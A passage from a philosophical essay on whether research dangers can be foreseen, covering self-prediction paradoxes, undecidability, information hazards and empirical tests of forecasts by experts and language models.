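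Popper also gave a more intuitive version, which he named after Tristram Shandy, the narrator of an eighteenth-century novel who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it. Svozil describes the problem in *Undecidability everywhere?*: to predict yourself completely, you have to predict yourself predicting yourself completely, and so on without end. This argument isn't conclusive, because a predictor might have a shortcut. A program that prints the multiples of 5 in order could first print a correct prediction that the thousandth will be 5,000, without simulating itself.

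A short proof by the physicist David Wolpert avoids this weakness. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), he considers any device that answers yes or no to a question somebody gives it. Suppose the question is "Will your answer to this question be no?" If the device answers yes, the right answer is no, and if it answers no, the right answer is yes. The device therefore cannot answer correctly.

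The proof makes no assumptions about the laws of physics or the device's computational power. It holds even in a finite, deterministic universe and even for a device that could solve the halting problem.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) compares his results to the halting theorem, and both proofs use the same trick. CONTRARY does the opposite of whatever HALTS outputs about it, and the correct answer to Wolpert's question is the opposite of whatever the device answers. Svozil writes out the halting proof with a subroutine called PREDICT, and notes that Popper was considering these issues in the 1940s. The halting proof depends on programs that might run forever, but Wolpert's proof doesn't, so setting a time limit, such as a three-year grant, doesn't avoid his result.

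Yet the proof has little to do with the future. Wolpert notes that it holds even if the device answers after the event, or if someone has already given it the correct value. The device fails because its answer changes what the right answer is. Whether a metal mixture such as 9,014 burns does not depend on what the reviewers write about it.

The proof also doesn't rule out that another predictor could succeed. An engineer who has read the device's code may be able to tell that it will answer "no" to Wolpert's question. Adding helpers to the device doesn't remove the problem, because together they count as one larger device with an unanswerable question of its own, but an outsider such as the engineer isn't part of that device.

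Two outsiders cannot always both predict each other correctly. Suppose somebody asks Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right. Wolpert proves that in any group of devices that people can set up independently of one another, at most one can predict all the others.

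Predictions can also fail because something reacts to them. Takács describes a machine with a red bulb and a blue bulb. At 11:59 a predictor must press a red or blue button to indicate which bulb will be lit at noon. A sensor detects which button it pressed and lights the other bulb, so the predictor fails even though it knows exactly how the machine works. As Takács reports, the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers argue that this paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the same universe as the machine, the prediction reaches the machine, and the machine does the opposite. If the predictor had put its prediction in a sealed envelope, it could have been right. Takács objects that nobody can keep a prediction secret from themselves, so self-prediction remains a problem. That seems correct, but a review panel is not usually trying to predict its own decisions.

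If a reviewer warns that the dust will catch fire, the laboratory may prevent the fire by grinding the metal in argon. The warning was then useful, although it was wrong as a forecast. A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will respond to a forecast. Wolpert rejects Donald MacKay's earlier claim that no prediction about a person's future can account for that person learning of it. His reason is that control engineers routinely solve problems of this sort. He also criticizes Popper, and thinks some of Popper's terms have no formal meaning.

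A defender of Popper could reply that science as a whole has no outside predictor. If all scientists and their machines count as one device, Wolpert's proof gives a question they cannot answer correctly, such as whether they will eventually answer "no" to that same question. But it is hard to see why any laboratory's safety would depend on the answer, and nobody could answer it by doing more research either.

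### Questions that nobody can ask yet

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that scientists' questions change along with their answers. He thought that most of the questions scientists now work on could not even have been raised a generation earlier. The ancients knew a great deal about swords, but they didn't know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, and wouldn't have understood if told, because they had neither concept. Each answer also raises new questions, so the questions of future science depend on answers that nobody has yet. Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Virmajoki (2023) quotes in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, similarly argued that to predict the invention of a radically new concept, people would have to work out the concept, and then its invention would no longer be in the future.

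Rescher's argument also makes it hard to estimate how many dangers remain unknown. Geologists can estimate how much gold is still in the ground because they know how big the earth is, but nobody knows how much there is to discover. Nobody can therefore work out what share of possible hazards people have already described.

Rescher is persuasive about the content of discoveries, but less so about the harm they might do. People in 1890 had no concept of radioactivity, but they could have asked whether carrying a certain mineral in a pocket would make somebody ill, and they could have tried to find out by keeping a lump of it in a cage of mice. People have had words for illness, fire, poison and theft for thousands of years. A hazard involves serious harm, and most serious harms are familiar kinds even if their causes are new.

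Still, people may be able to ask a question but have no reason to ask it. A chemist in 1890 had no particular reason to expose mice to this mineral rather than to any of thousands of others, and wouldn't have known how long to wait or what signs of illness to look for.

Forecasts about the kind of discovery can be more or less specific, and Rescher held that the more detailed an estimate is, the less secure it is. Someone may be fairly sure that a tree is between 20 and 30 feet tall, and completely sure that it is between one inch and 100 yards. Similarly, a reviewer can safely predict that something in a research programme might hurt somebody, but this is true of almost every programme and gives no reason to refuse any of them. A useful forecast has to be vague enough to have some support and specific enough to affect a decision. One example, which requires no new concepts, is "Some of these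 films may block the radiation that scanners use."

When research leads to a radically new concept, there may be no useful forecast between the very detailed and the very vague. This is probably the best philosophical argument that people cannot know some dangers in advance. It applies only to hazards of a kind nobody can yet describe, and it does not establish how common those are.

### Whether a justified prediction is already a discovery

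Finocchiaro gave another argument in 1973 that does not depend on missing concepts. Virmajoki presents it using a theory T that implies a surprising fact D, which nobody has observed. Scientists who do not already believe D cannot have enough justification for T. Once somebody observes D, the observation may lead scientists to believe T, but by then it is too late to predict D. So nobody can be justified in predicting a discovery before it is made.

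This overlooks that scientists may have other evidence for T. In 1846, before anybody had recognised Neptune as a planet, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Observers in Berlin then found Neptune close to that position.

Belief also comes in degrees. If T implies D, then D is true whenever T is, so the probability of D is at least as high as the probability of T:

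P(D) ≥ P(T)

If a chemist is 60% confident in a theory that implies a particular dust will burn, they should be at least 60% confident that it will burn, even before anyone has tested it. That confidence is well short of a discovery, but it is a good reason to keep the dust away from flames.

Finocchiaro could reply that Le Verrier had in effect already discovered Neptune at his desk. That is a reasonable use of "discovered", but it means the argument does not count against most reviewers, since discovering a fire risk at a desk is just what they want to do. The argument does matter for information hazards such as the scanner paint, because a reviewer cannot justify a prediction of the exact recipe without already having it, though they could predict without it that some film will probably work.

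### Possibilities that nobody can list

In *Artificial intelligence* (July 2026), Roli, Succi and Kauffman distinguish unpredictable outcomes from *unprestatable* ones. The roll of a die is unpredictable, but everybody knows it will be one of six numbers. A process is unprestatable if nobody can list its possible outcomes beforehand, because the range of possibilities changes in ways nobody can predict. Their main examples are the evolution of living things and some human art. They consider current AI systems unpredictable to some extent but not unprestatable.

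One example from evolution is the swim bladder, a gas-filled organ that many fish use to control how deep they float. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) describes how it evolved from the lungs of lungfish, and argues that nobody could have deduced the new use from the old one. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) concludes that people cannot write equations for how life will evolve, because they do not know beforehand which quantities to include.

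*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) gives a general argument for this view, using the example of a screwdriver. The number of uses of a screwdriver, alone or with other objects, is indefinite, and these uses have no natural order, unlike the whole numbers. It supposedly follows that no procedure can list all the uses, or even search for new ones.

The uses of a screwdriver have no natural order, but it doesn't follow that they can't be listed. The guests at a party have no natural order either, and the host can list them. A computer could in principle print every possible text of up to 1,000 characters, and the printout would include every use of a screwdriver that can be described in that space. The list would be useless, because almost all of it would be nonsense and nobody could pick out the uses that work. So the difficulty is recognising a good idea, and that doesn't require a complete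 list. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, infer from the lack of a list that only organisms can exploit new uses of things, and that AI research in its present form cannot produce true general intelligence. But a machine could find one new use for a screwdriver without being able to list them all, just as people do.

It may be possible to prove something about all the possibilities even if nobody can list them. Nobody has to list the future rows of rule 146 to know that none of them will contain a new run of three black cells. A chemist can't list everything somebody might do with a kilogram of a metal mixture, but can calculate the most heat it could give off by burning in air. That maximum applies even to uses nobody has thought of yet.

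It does not cover cases where a small object sets off something much larger. In 1946, at Los Alamos, the physicist Louis Slotin used a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around a plutonium core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died of radiation poisoning nine days later. Nobody in 1900 could have listed this among the dangers of screwdrivers, but by 1946 physicists at Los Alamos knew from studying plutonium that the experiment could kill somebody. A hazard may be impossible to describe half a century in advance but obvious by the time somebody proposes the experiment, which is when a funder has to judge it.

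### Judging research without predicting its results

Some philosophers have argued that the value of research cannot be known until it is finished, which is very close to the claim about its dangers. Virmajoki quotes Shaw's summary of Paul Feyerabend's argument that people judge whether research is worth pursuing by standards taken from present knowledge, but the research may overturn those standards. The right standards would be the ones that exist once the research is finished. If the same reasoning applied to danger, reviewing research before its results exist would be pointless.

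The argument's weak point is the step from "may overturn" to "can tell only afterwards", because a standard that research occasionally overturns can still be right nearly all the time. The possibility that the metals search will lead to a new theory of fire is a poor reason to ignore everything chemists know about burning dust.

Virmajoki makes three replies to the view that the future of science is unpredictable. The first is that the usual arguments assume radical changes in scientific knowledge. Such changes may come, but nobody knows how large they will be, so he recommends working out different scenarios for different assumptions. These scenarios could help a laboratory prepare, for example by deciding in advance whom to tell if a result looks dangerous. They are less useful against Rescher's argument, since people can write scenarios only about things they can describe.

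His second reply is that people can know important things about future research without knowing its results. For example, nobody can predict whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but governments pay for expensive fusion experiments because the experiments have a good chance of finding out.

The third is that the study of the future should help people understand what might happen and question what they take for granted, rather than try to predict particular events. That may be a sensible aim for a research field, but a funder has to approve or refuse each application, and needs some idea of how likely the various scenarios are.

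The fusion example is the most useful of these for judging danger. It is often easier to tell that an experiment will answer a question than what the answer will be. If the laboratory proposes to measure how much scanner radiation passes through each of 5,000 metal films, a reviewer may have no idea whether any of them will hide a suitcase's contents. But the reviewer can be fairly sure the laboratory will know by the end of the grant, and can ask before the work starts who else will see the results.

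## Differences between running a program and doing research

The results and conjectures about undecidability and irreducibility concern programs, so they matter to a funder only if a research direction is enough like a program. Some writers assume it is. *Causality, Information and Biological Computation* (2015) infers from the halting problem that people have to proceed "by testing and only by testing", and extends this to natural systems. *The Epistemic Landscape* (2020) holds that the scientific method as a whole is subject to the Church-Turing thesis, because scientists make forecasts.

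### What corresponds to what

Beggs, Costa and Tucker (2009), in *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms*, model a technician following written instructions as a Turing machine. They model the equipment as an oracle, a black box that the machine can query but whose inner workings it cannot access. Aharonov, Cotler and Qi (2021), in *Quantum Algorithmic Measurement*, treat an experiment as a generalised algorithm whose input is a physical system instead of a string. The table draws the same kind of comparison and adds the property a reviewer wants to test.

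| Computing | Research | In the metals search |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The methods, and the rules for choosing what to do next | Mix, grind, heat and measure |
| Input | The part of nature under study | The metals |
| Step | One operation, measurement or decision | Heating one sample |
| Output | The yield | A list of properties and some jars of powder |
| Tested property | Whether the yield contains a hazard | Whether a dust burns in damp air |

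### Experiments add facts from nature

Given a starting row, the eight entries of rule 30 determine every later row without further input. The plan for the metals search does not determine whether mixture 9,014 burns, because that also depends on the metals. Forecasts from a theory are computations, as *The Epistemic Landscape* assumes, but the measurements that test the theory come from outside the computation.

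Aharonov and colleagues describe an X-ray experiment on a crystal in which the experimenter controls the camera and the computer but learns about the crystal only through the X-rays that pass between the crystal and the apparatus. They measure the resources an experiment needs by adding the number of elementary operations in the apparatus to the number of times the experimenter consults the hidden system. Computational irreducibility concerns the work of deducing consequences from known rules, so it applies to the operations but not to the consultations.

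This weakens I2, the premise that some research directions are irreducible processes whose yield is a later state. A chemist who cannot tell whether a dust will burn usually lacks a fact, such as how much heat the alloy gives off, and might find it in a handbook or measure it in an afternoon. If the proposed experiment is the only way to get the fact, no amount of computing can replace it, and the case for learning by doing is stronger than irreducibility could make it. But that case rests on ordinary ignorance about nature, and it no longer holds once somebody finds the fact another way.

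Carnegie Mellon's *Computational Epistemology* plays down the difference by comparing the halting problem with the philosopher David Hume's question of whether bread will ever cease to nourish us. "This program never halts" and "bread always nourishes" are both claims that one observation can refute but no number of observations can establish. The page likens the question about bread to an infinite noodle that nobody can finish, and the halting problem to a hard sweet that fits in the mouth but never dissolves. The two problems are much alike if the aim is certainty. The difference still matters to a reviewer, because anyone can work through a program's steps in an office, whereas testing whether bread nourishes requires someone to eat it.

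The number of consultations isn't fixed either. Aharonov and colleagues studied how to find out whether the law governing a quantum system changes over time. For an abstract version of this task, they proved that an experimenter who can keep several samples in a joint quantum state needs exponentially fewer resources than one who measures each sample separately.

An experiment can also be slow for purely physical reasons. Beggs and colleagues imagine measuring an unknown mass by firing a test mass at it at one metre per second. A lighter test mass bounces back, a heavier one carries on, and the experimenter waits for it to pass a flag a metre away. If the test mass is m and the unknown mass is μ, the wait in seconds is

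(m + μ) / |m − μ|

Suppose the unknown mass is 0.5 kg. A test mass of 0.4 kg reaches its flag in 9 seconds, one of 0.499 kg takes about 17 minutes, and one of 0.499999 kg takes almost 12 days. A test mass of exactly 0.5 kg stops and never reaches its flag. Beggs and colleagues prove that for some masses, no procedure can find more than a limited number of digits. But few safety questions need the digits beyond that limit. To check whether the object is too heavy for a shelf, the nine-second test may be enough.

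### One proposal and all possible programs

The theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but a reviewer has only one proposal to judge. This undermines U4, which gets the order of the quantifiers wrong. The lack of a method that settles every case does not imply that there are particular cases nobody can settle.

*Computability and Physical Theories* (2018) correctly concludes that deciding whether programs halt "will never become routine". People will always need new ideas, but a new idea can settle a particular case. The paper, written while Fermat's Last Theorem was still open, gives the example of a program that takes any whole number n above 2 and answers whether xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. A program that tried every combination would never halt if there were no solution, and the paper describes it as unclear whether a suitable program exists.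 Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, which showed that a program that always prints "no" gives the right answer.

Undecidability also requires infinitely many cases. *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability* (2011) argues that no procedure can tell, for every state of a population, whether evolution could ever reach it. The argument applies to any system that moves among infinitely many distinct possibilities. That may include science as a whole, but it excludes a three-year search through 20,000 mixtures, which has a finite number of cases.

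### Researchers can change course

A laboratory can change its plan in response to its results, whereas rule 30 has no step for switching to rule 90 at row 500. After its first 200 results, for example, the laboratory can drop all the mixtures that contain magnesium and spend the rest of the money on something else.

An application states a question and some methods but leaves many choices open. This makes prediction harder, because the research direction has no single set of results to forecast. A defender of I2 can count the researchers as part of the process, but then a forecast has to cover their decisions as well as the metals.

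Research can be stopped partway, which helps with safety. The argument from irreducibility concludes that people can learn of some dangers only by pursuing the research, but part of the research may be enough to reveal them. If a laboratory plans to test 20,000 mixtures and three of the first 200 catch fire, it has learned of the danger after 1% of the work, and a stopping rule could require it to pause there.

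That depends on a warning arriving before the harm. Wolfram's adding machine worked for every input up to 62, then failed at 63 without warning. Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, recommends treating undecidable problems as people treat open questions about nature, using a method that converges on the truth but never signals when it has reached it. A simple method of this kind for harmful programs is to call a program "harmless" from the start and switch to "harmful" if it ever does harm. The tester changes the verdict at most once and ends up right about every program. This would be a terrible way to run a laboratory, because the tester would learn that an experiment was dangerous only when the accident happened.

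### Harm depends on people and defences

Whether a program turns 7 into 49 depends only on the program, but whether a recipe for scanner paint does harm also depends on what kind of scanner airports use, whether guards open suitcases, what the paint costs and whether anybody wants to smuggle something. The same recipe would have been a curiosity in 1930, when airports had no scanners. The last row of the table is therefore misleading, because whether a yield "contains a hazard" depends on both the yield and the rest of the world, so no test of the yield alone can determine it.

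This weakens I3, the premise that in some research the existence of a hazard depends on details that only the full run supplies. The full run may supply the recipe, but the hazard also depends on whether smugglers use it. A laboratory could complete the metals search, publish everything and still not know for years whether it had made air travel less safe. So pursuing research may not be sufficient for learning its dangers, even where it is necessary.

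People can also reduce a research direction's dangers without predicting what it will produce. For example, an airport that opens one bag in twenty at random has some protection against any paint that someone might invent to hide objects from its scanners.

Enlarging the program to include the airports and the smugglers would mean simulating a large part of human society. Nobody can write down the rules of that process, so missing facts would again be the main obstacle to prediction.

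### A simulated fire and a simulated recipe

Premise I4, that doing the same work in any form amounts to pursuing the research, is easier to defend than the other premises when the danger is an information hazard. Simulation protects people when only the real thing can cause the harm, as with a fire, but not when a description is enough, as with the recipe for the scanner paint.

Small trials differ in the same way. Chemists who lack the facts for a simulation can set light to a gram of dust and get a small fire. There is no small version of a recipe, and a laboratory that finds it while painting one square centimetre has found all of it. (Some physical hazards do not scale down either. If a fungus spreads by itself, one spore may be as dangerous as a kilogram.)

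A reviewer might try to learn whether a danger exists without learning what it is. Suppose a sealed computer simulates 5,000 metal films and prints only "yes" if at least one of them would hide a suitcase's contents, and "no" otherwise. This gives little protection if the reviewer can choose which films to include. If exactly one film works, a run on half the films reveals which half contains it, and each further run halves the number that remain. Thirteen answers are enough to identify the film, since 2^13 is 8,192. To prevent this, whoever runs the computer would have to fix the list in advance and allow only one question.

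Even a single "yes" is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, because a competent smuggler can learn from it that a search would be worthwhile. A refusal may also reveal something. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's terms, includes the *attention hazard*, in which drawing attention to an idea raises the risk even if people already know the idea. For example, a funder who rejects one application in 300 on safety grounds and publishes the reason shows everybody where to look.

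Assessment can still be worthwhile, because the harm comes from spreading the information. If two reviewers work out how to make the paint and tell only the people who design scanners, the world is probably safer than if a laboratory had worked it out and published it.

### Research that is itself a computation

Some research, such as the search for a mathematical proof, takes no input from nature and is almost the same as running a program. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) describes the most basic kind of proof search as a generate-and-test algorithm, in which a computer goes through possible proofs one by one and checks whether each proves the given statement. All the axioms and rules are given at the start, so the computer needs no further facts.

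Even so, finding a proof need not be irreducible. With an alphabet of 30 symbols there are about 10^148 strings of 100 symbols, so a search that tried every string would never reach a proof of any interesting length. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI model's work on about 4,000 open problems. The model produced 372 results, using an average of about three hours of ordinary computing for each, and OpenAI released them in October 2026. Of these, 63% solve the whole problem and another 27% solve special cases. The model must have skipped almost everything that an exhaustive search would have tried.

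Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, distinguish three meanings of automating a branch of mathematics. The first is deciding whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible for arithmetic. The second is finding a proof of every statement that has one, which plain search achieves, but too slowly to be useful. The third is doing mathematicians' work at an affordable price, which they discuss but do not settle. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of the 372 results cost between $100 and $1,000.

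Computer searches for particular objects are similar. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, any two of which agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a grid in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2^446,224 possible grids. Nobody could write a comparable checker for danger, because the danger depends on facts about scanners and smugglers that the grid doesn't contain.

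Training an AI model is also a computation. The program is the training code, the input is the data together with the random numbers the model starts from, a step is one adjustment of the model's internal numbers, and the output is the finished model. Nobody knows how to work out in detail, from the code and data alone, what a large model will be able to do, so I2 may well be true of training. I4 is true almost by definition, because an exact simulation of a training run produces the model itself, ready for use. A developer who wants to know the dangers beforehand has to rely on smaller models and approximate forecasts. The alternative is to train the model and test it with safeguards in place. The harm it does after that still depends on its users and on other people's defences.

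### No formula for the length of a proof

No rule exists that funders could use to turn the wording of a question into a budget that is certain to be enough for a proof.

Take a formal system that includes arithmetic and proves no false statement about whether programs stop. Suppose that some computable function f gave a limit, so that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A computer could then find out whether any statement S is a theorem:

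1. It counts the symbols in S and calculates f(n).
2. It lists every string of up to f(n) symbols, of which there are finitely many.
3. It checks whether any of them is a proof of S, and outputs "yes" if it finds one and "no" if it doesn't.

The "no" would be reliable, because if S were a theorem, one of its proofs would be on the list. Now let S be the statement that program P stops on input x. If P stops, the record of its run provides a proof of S. If P never stops, S is false and has no proof. The three steps would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such function f exists.

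This holds however fast f grows. Even if f(n) is 10^(10^n), some theorems have no proof that short. Calude and Staiger strengthen a 1983 theorem by Joel Spencer and add that no program can pick out the theorems whose shortest proofs exceed the limit.

The result does limit what can be concluded from a given amount of research effort. Suppose a bank pays for a search for a proof that its cipher is weak, and sets the budget by a formula based on the length of the statement to be proved. If the search fails, the bank cannot conclude that no proof exists, because no such formula justifies that conclusion for every statement.

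Proof lengths do have a limit for statements of a given size. There are only finitely many statements of n symbols, so among the theorems there must be one whose shortest proof is the longest. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) gives a limit in terms of running times. A program that searches for a proof of S is only slightly longer than S itself, so it either stops within the longest finite run of any program that size or never stops. Similarly, the Goldbach program fits into a 25-state machine, so it will either find a counterexample and do its harm within the longest finite run of any such machine or never do it. This limit doesn't help anyone waiting for the outcome, because even for six states, the number of steps in the longest known finite run is too large to write out.

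In some branches of mathematics, there is a computable limit on how long the shortest proof of a theorem of a given length can be. Calude and Staiger mention first-order Euclidean geometry, which is decidable. A computer can therefore determine which statements of n symbols are theorems, find the shortest proof of each, and report the length of the longest of these proofs.

The length of a proof also differs from the effort of finding it. Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to show that the general fifth-degree equation has no solution in radicals, and Niels Abel later needed nine. Changing the axioms can affect a proof's length much more. Chaitin measured how hard theorems are to prove by both the information in the axioms and the size of the proofs. Davis (1998), in *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*, recalls Gödel's result that a stronger system can shorten the proofs of some theorems by as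 much as any given computable function. A researcher who is stuck may therefore do better to look for a new axiom than to keep searching for a proof from the existing ones.

The theorem also concerns the worst case. *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) points out that people can still study how often various lengths occur among randomly generated formulas. Funders can similarly study records of past projects, provided the records are up to date. djbinder describes how AI systems helped settle dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, within a few months of 2026. The failed attempts to settle the hypothesis since 1859 turned out to be a poor guide to how much work remained.

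The duration of most laboratory work is easier to predict. At 50 mixtures a day, testing 20,000 mixtures takes 400 days. The researchers do not know what they will find, but the theorem about proofs does not apply to that uncertainty.

### Irreducibility as a working assumption for regulators

*Governing the Rule Space* (Uricchio and Scagliola, 2026) applies irreducibility to the question of how Europe should regulate quantum technologies, and it is unusually careful about how much of the idea carries over from computing. Uricchio, a professor of tax law, and Scagliola, a professor of electroacoustic composition, say nobody can maintain that a legal system is an automaton or that irreducibility has been demonstrated in regulation. They adopt it only as a hypothesis. They argue that if some social and technical changes have no sufficiently reliable shortcut for predicting them, then regulation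 based on prediction alone is fragile, and regulators must also learn by applying rules under controlled conditions and revising them.

In their seven-step procedure, regulators describe the present situation, draw up several kinds of rules, discard any that conflict with fixed constraints such as fundamental rights, compare the likely effects of the rest, choose a combination, monitor it, and revise or end it. Their example is Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers of quantum components. The combination might include pilot production lines, public purchasing, agreements with trusted countries and common standards. An annual review would check the market against published thresholds, such as one for how few suppliers it depends on. If the market crossed a threshold, the authority would have to reconsider its choice and give reasons.

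The caution is right, but it means that irreducibility adds very little to the argument. The hypothesis requires only that nobody can predict well enough. The advice would be the same whether the process has no shortcut, facts are missing, or companies react to the rules. Uricchio and Scagliola acknowledge that monitoring, experiment and revision come from older approaches to regulation. They also cite Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on coarse-graining and want regulators to keep predicting wherever a coarse description is good enough. They call their framework a proposal of unproven effectiveness and suggest comparing decisions made with and without it.

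Uricchio and Scagliola's advice suits supply chains better than dangerous research. A regulator who finds after a year that a subsidy has made Europe more dependent on one supplier can change the subsidy, but nobody can recall a paint recipe that has been public for a year. They partly allow for this by saying that their framework does not replace precaution and by discarding unacceptable rules before anyone tries them. But to discard a rule in advance, a regulator has to predict that its effects would be unacceptable. When harm is irreversible, safety depends mostly on that early step, and a real lack of shortcuts for prediction would do the most damage there.

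## Forecasts of research results tested against the outcome

How well people can predict the results of research is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested thousands of forecasts by people and by AI models. If research were irreducible in the strongest sense, so that nobody could learn anything about its results except by doing it, these forecasts would do no better than chance. Forecasts that do better show that a funder can know something about the results beforehand. They don't prove that there is a shortcut to every detail, just as knowing the width of row 1,000 of rule 30 doesn't give the colours of its cells.

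A fair test needs forecasters who haven't seen the results. It also needs a sensible baseline, because someone who predicts that every new drug will fail will usually be right without knowing anything about any of them.

### Markets and panels of experts

In the early 2010s psychologists repeated dozens of published experiments to see whether they would get the same results. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) let other researchers trade shares that paid out if a particular study replicated, so a share's price was roughly the group's estimate of the probability of success. Counting a price above 50% as a prediction of success, the traders were right about 29 of the 41 completed replications, or 71%. This was modestly better than predicting failure every time, which would have scored 61% because only 16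 of the 41 studies replicated.

Predicting the size of an effect is harder than predicting whether it will replicate. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 incentives. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, and experts with more citations or a higher academic rank did no better. A funder trying to predict a study's result would therefore probably do better to average several reviewers' forecasts than to ask the most eminent reviewer.

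### Keeping the results out of the training data

Language models allow much larger tests because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. But their training data includes a great deal of scientific literature, which may contain the results they are supposed to predict.

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and made a copy of each with the results changed. Neuroscientists picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time and language models 81.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. To check whether the models had memorised the abstracts, the researchers looked for text that was hard to compress but that the models rated as highly probable. The abstracts didn't show this sign of memorisation, though the Gettysburg Address did. The models also did no better on papers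 from early 2023 than on later ones from that year.

Picking the real abstract from a pair is easier than predicting a result from a proposal, because the parts of the real abstract fit together. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on backwards text also did very well on this test. High scores may therefore come from patterns in how neuroscientists write up their work. Such patterns can still predict results, but reviewers can't look for them in the results section of a grant application, because it doesn't have one.

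*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects (1 would be perfect). The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data, but low for field experiments, which test people in their ordinary surroundings.

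*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on papers that first became public after each model's training data ended, the most direct safeguard against a model having already seen the results. Economists often register a plan before they run a trial. Vivalt gave models these plans and compared their forecasts with the published results. The screened sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Models could not search the web and were asked to flag any result they remembered. They flagged none for these papers, although they did flag some for papers that Vivalt had excluded because part of the results was already public.

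The newest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect (a standard deviation measures how much the outcome typically varies between people). That sounds impressive, but most effects in such trials are small, so somebody who always predicted no effect would often be close too. Mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, gives a better comparison:

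| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Some of the remaining error comes from the trials themselves, which measure the true effect imprecisely because they include a limited number of people. The ranges that the model gave as 80% likely to contain the result did contain it about 80% of the time. However, a few papers with results far from what anyone would have guessed accounted for much of the total error. A reviewer looking for danger may care most about papers like these.

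### Predicting AI experiments

AI researchers can run new experiments so that forecasters don't already know the results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two research ideas would work better. The best general models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, but a model trained specifically on earlier comparisons got 77% right on the same kind of question. The results were therefore at least partly predictable, even though o3 could not predict them.

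Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to propose 288 changes to programs that perform tasks such as recognising dog breeds. They asked for improvements in half of the cases and plausible changes for the worse in the rest. Five models then predicted each program's new score from its code, its old score and the proposed change. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in results overall, but 94% on one task and 39% on another.

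Bansal and colleagues warn that every model underestimated large changes. Where a score rose by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of about 1.2. An uncertain forecaster should predict something closer to the average, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. Their figures also imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a rise of one standard deviation, the actual rise averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will underestimate the size of the most extreme results, which remains a practical problem for a reviewer.

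In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models against a harder baseline. The models predicted the scores of 1,173 AI experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same series. Scores often change little from one experiment to the next, so repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Results also vary slightly each time the same experiment is run. By repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each, they estimated that this variation would give even an ideal forecaster an error of at least 0.21. The models' error was about halfway between these two figures.

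Earlier results seem to help a lot in forecasting later ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments and found that models ranked new experiments much better after learning from past ones in the same setting. Learning from past experiments could improve the ranking more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer. A funder may likewise be able to forecast a project's second year much better than its first. This supports funding research in stages when the dangers appear gradually.

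### Choosing which experiments to run

Someone who can foresee an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. TasteVal is mainly meant to measure how much work such foresight saves. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight research problems with no published solutions, including choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. They keep the details secret so that future models can't learn them.

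A model, acting as the researcher, proposes an experiment. A separate coding agent carries it out and reports the result, and the researcher decides what to try next. Every run uses the same coding agent, so a model that programs well but has poor ideas gains no advantage. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip used for training AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, paid them to read up on the subject beforehand, and gave them the same coding agent and time limits. The best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

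Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, meaning it could match a given score with less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), mainly because there are only eight problems. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

So the amount of experimenting needed to reach a result can vary, whereas it would be fixed if every experiment were an unavoidable step in a computation. Someone with better judgement could have skipped much of the experts' work. But the model still had to run experiments, and it had a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. Four problems are too few to be sure of the effect, but the drop is a discouraging sign for safety reviewers, who have no scoring rule for danger.

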